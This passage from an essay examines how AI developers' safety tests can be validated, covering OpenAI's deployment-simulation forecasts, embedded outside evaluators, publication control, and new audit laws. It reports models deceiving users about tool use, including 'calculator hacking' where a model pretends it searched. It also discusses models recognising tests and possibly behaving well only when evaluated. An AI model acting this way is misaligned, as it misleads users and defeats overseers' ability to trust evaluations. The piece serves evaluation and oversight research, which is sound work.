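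This won't work for rare failures. One behaviour tracked by Williams and colleagues occurred in 35 of every 100,000 responses, so a sample of 2,000 would usually contain one case or none. A model would have to do most of the labelling, preferably one from another company to reduce the risk of self-preference. The model's mistakes can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable exchanges. If the true failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, the measured rate will fall only from 2.6% to 1.8%. To correct for this, people need to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged exchanges.

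### OpenAI's check of its own forecasts

Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, have published one of the few studies that compares a developer's pre-release forecasts with what its models then did. In a method they call deployment simulation, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. The share of responses that showed a given kind of misbehaviour was their forecast for that behaviour. After release, they labelled real conversations with the new model in the same way.

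Williams and colleagues used the simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to deceiving users about tool use. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlated with the real rates at .91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is very high, but it comes from only three models (60 combinations of behaviour and model), and much of it reflects some behaviours always being more common than others. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's rates for nine kinds of banned content. The simulation's forecasts correlate with these rates at about .92, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about .88.

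Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues had registered a harder test. Their main hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming no change, failed. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = .66). They also predicted that the simulation would beat forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, and it did (p = .047).

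The simulation was better at predicting large changes. When the rate of some banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the existing tests. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This happened 21 times as often as predicted, probably mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use.

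The study shows the benefits and limits of registration. Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts six weeks after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two errors, although each correction made the simulation look worse, and they warn against treating the .047 as confirmation. They published the results at each stage, so readers can follow these changes. But the abstract mentions only the comparison that favoured the simulation and omits the main hypothesis, which failed. GPT-5 also did the labelling, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work on the private conversations.

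The cooperation game should pass the same test as the simulation. If each new model behaves somewhat better than the last and is also somewhat better at games, game scores and behaviour will correlate across 12 models even if the game measures nothing about cooperation. The laboratory should check whether the game predicts the next model's behaviour better than the previous model's record does.

An agent that recognises the cooperation game as a test may also keep its agreements there and break them elsewhere, a problem that the simulation mostly avoids. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various records came from a test or from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. The laboratory could reduce this risk by hiding the same choices inside realistic tasks. Williams and colleagues used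 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff and had a model imitate the files and services an agent would have used. Another model did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones.

### Deciding what to publish

All these precautions can fail if the laboratory can block a bad result. It could run the study for five games and publish only the one that worked. So before anyone knows the outcomes, it should sign an agreement that the outside team will publish every result by a fixed date.

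This would reveal very little, because the team would publish only a game score and a failure rate for each of the 12 models, along with the definition of failure and the rules for choosing models. It could leave out the models' names, since anyone can recalculate a correlation from unlabelled pairs. The laboratory could also keep some games private so that nobody trains a model on them.

Evaluators' current contracts vary in how much control the developer has over publication. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has since given up any right to block METR's reports. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material or details of how its models are built, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator on those terms, and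 others, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's terms follow from a September 2026 pledge by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors.

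Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding aren't settled, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

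OpenAI announced its arrangements in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be cut, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
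- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

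Transluce's work comes closest to checking a test's validity. A later stage, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results affect decisions to release models. But OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use. With that scope, nobody would compare test scores with what customers' agents later did, so the laboratory's claim about its cooperation game would go unchecked.

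Critics focused on the assessors' limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, and it discloses that Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

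Employees may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an outsider studying the cooperation game would need staff to feel free to mention, for example, that the game had four earlier versions.

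### What the accord and the laws require

OpenAI presents its assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which it signed in September 2026 along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. A test meant to detect uncooperative agents could reasonably count as one of these systems. But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a method.

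Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes it as the first American law to require yearly independent audits of such companies' safety practices. The audits start in 2028. Each company will publish a redacted summary, and the full report will go to a state agency and the attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

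The auditor checks that a company complies with its own safety framework. If the framework requires the cooperation game to be run before every release, the auditor can confirm that the company ran it, but need not ask whether the game predicts anything. New York City's audits of hiring tools have the same gap. Another part of the Illinois law, which prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk from January 2027, may matter more for claims about validity. It could apply to a company that cited a safety test it knew to be worthless.

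California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors can't assess their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. They also can't take a job where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An ordinary fee from the audited company presumably doesn't count as such an interest, since few auditors could work if it did. The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary, state-approved class of auditor. The governor has ordered officials to speed up parts of both laws.

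The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary too. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

None of these arrangements has the random assignment, central funding and repeat measurements of the Gujarat pollution experiment. In Illinois the developer will hire its own auditor, as it does under the accord. Evaluators that raise their own money, as some non-profits do, avoid the financial part of the conflict of interest but still depend on the developer for access.

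### The case against outside validation

One objection is that outside studies take time and money, and small organisations can't do many of them. But 1,200 hours of labelling is not much for a large AI developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A stronger objection is that the models will be out of date before anyone knows how they behaved. However, OpenAI's measurement period ended three weeks after release, and the laboratory is trying to validate the game rather than any one model. Each new model adds to the evidence about the game, even after customers have stopped using the older ones.

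Logs contain customers' private business, and every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. These are good reasons to keep outsiders from copying logs or models, but much weaker reasons to refuse to run an outsider's program and release 12 pairs of numbers.

Outsiders may lack the skill to use a test well or interpret its results correctly. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit had only six days at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. With more time on site, they could have checked more of the analysis themselves.

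Poor set-up is easier to prevent. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to its Codex harness. The laboratory could write instructions for its cooperation game and watch the outsiders run it on an old model. It would have to raise any objections to how they used the game then, before the deployment results arrive.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement in Illinois because private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that both specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet has a point about general safety audits, where two competent auditors could easily disagree. The objection applies less to a validation study with a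 written definition of failure, a frozen test and one planned correlation, because the laboratory and its critics can argue about those choices before either side knows which answer the choices will favour.
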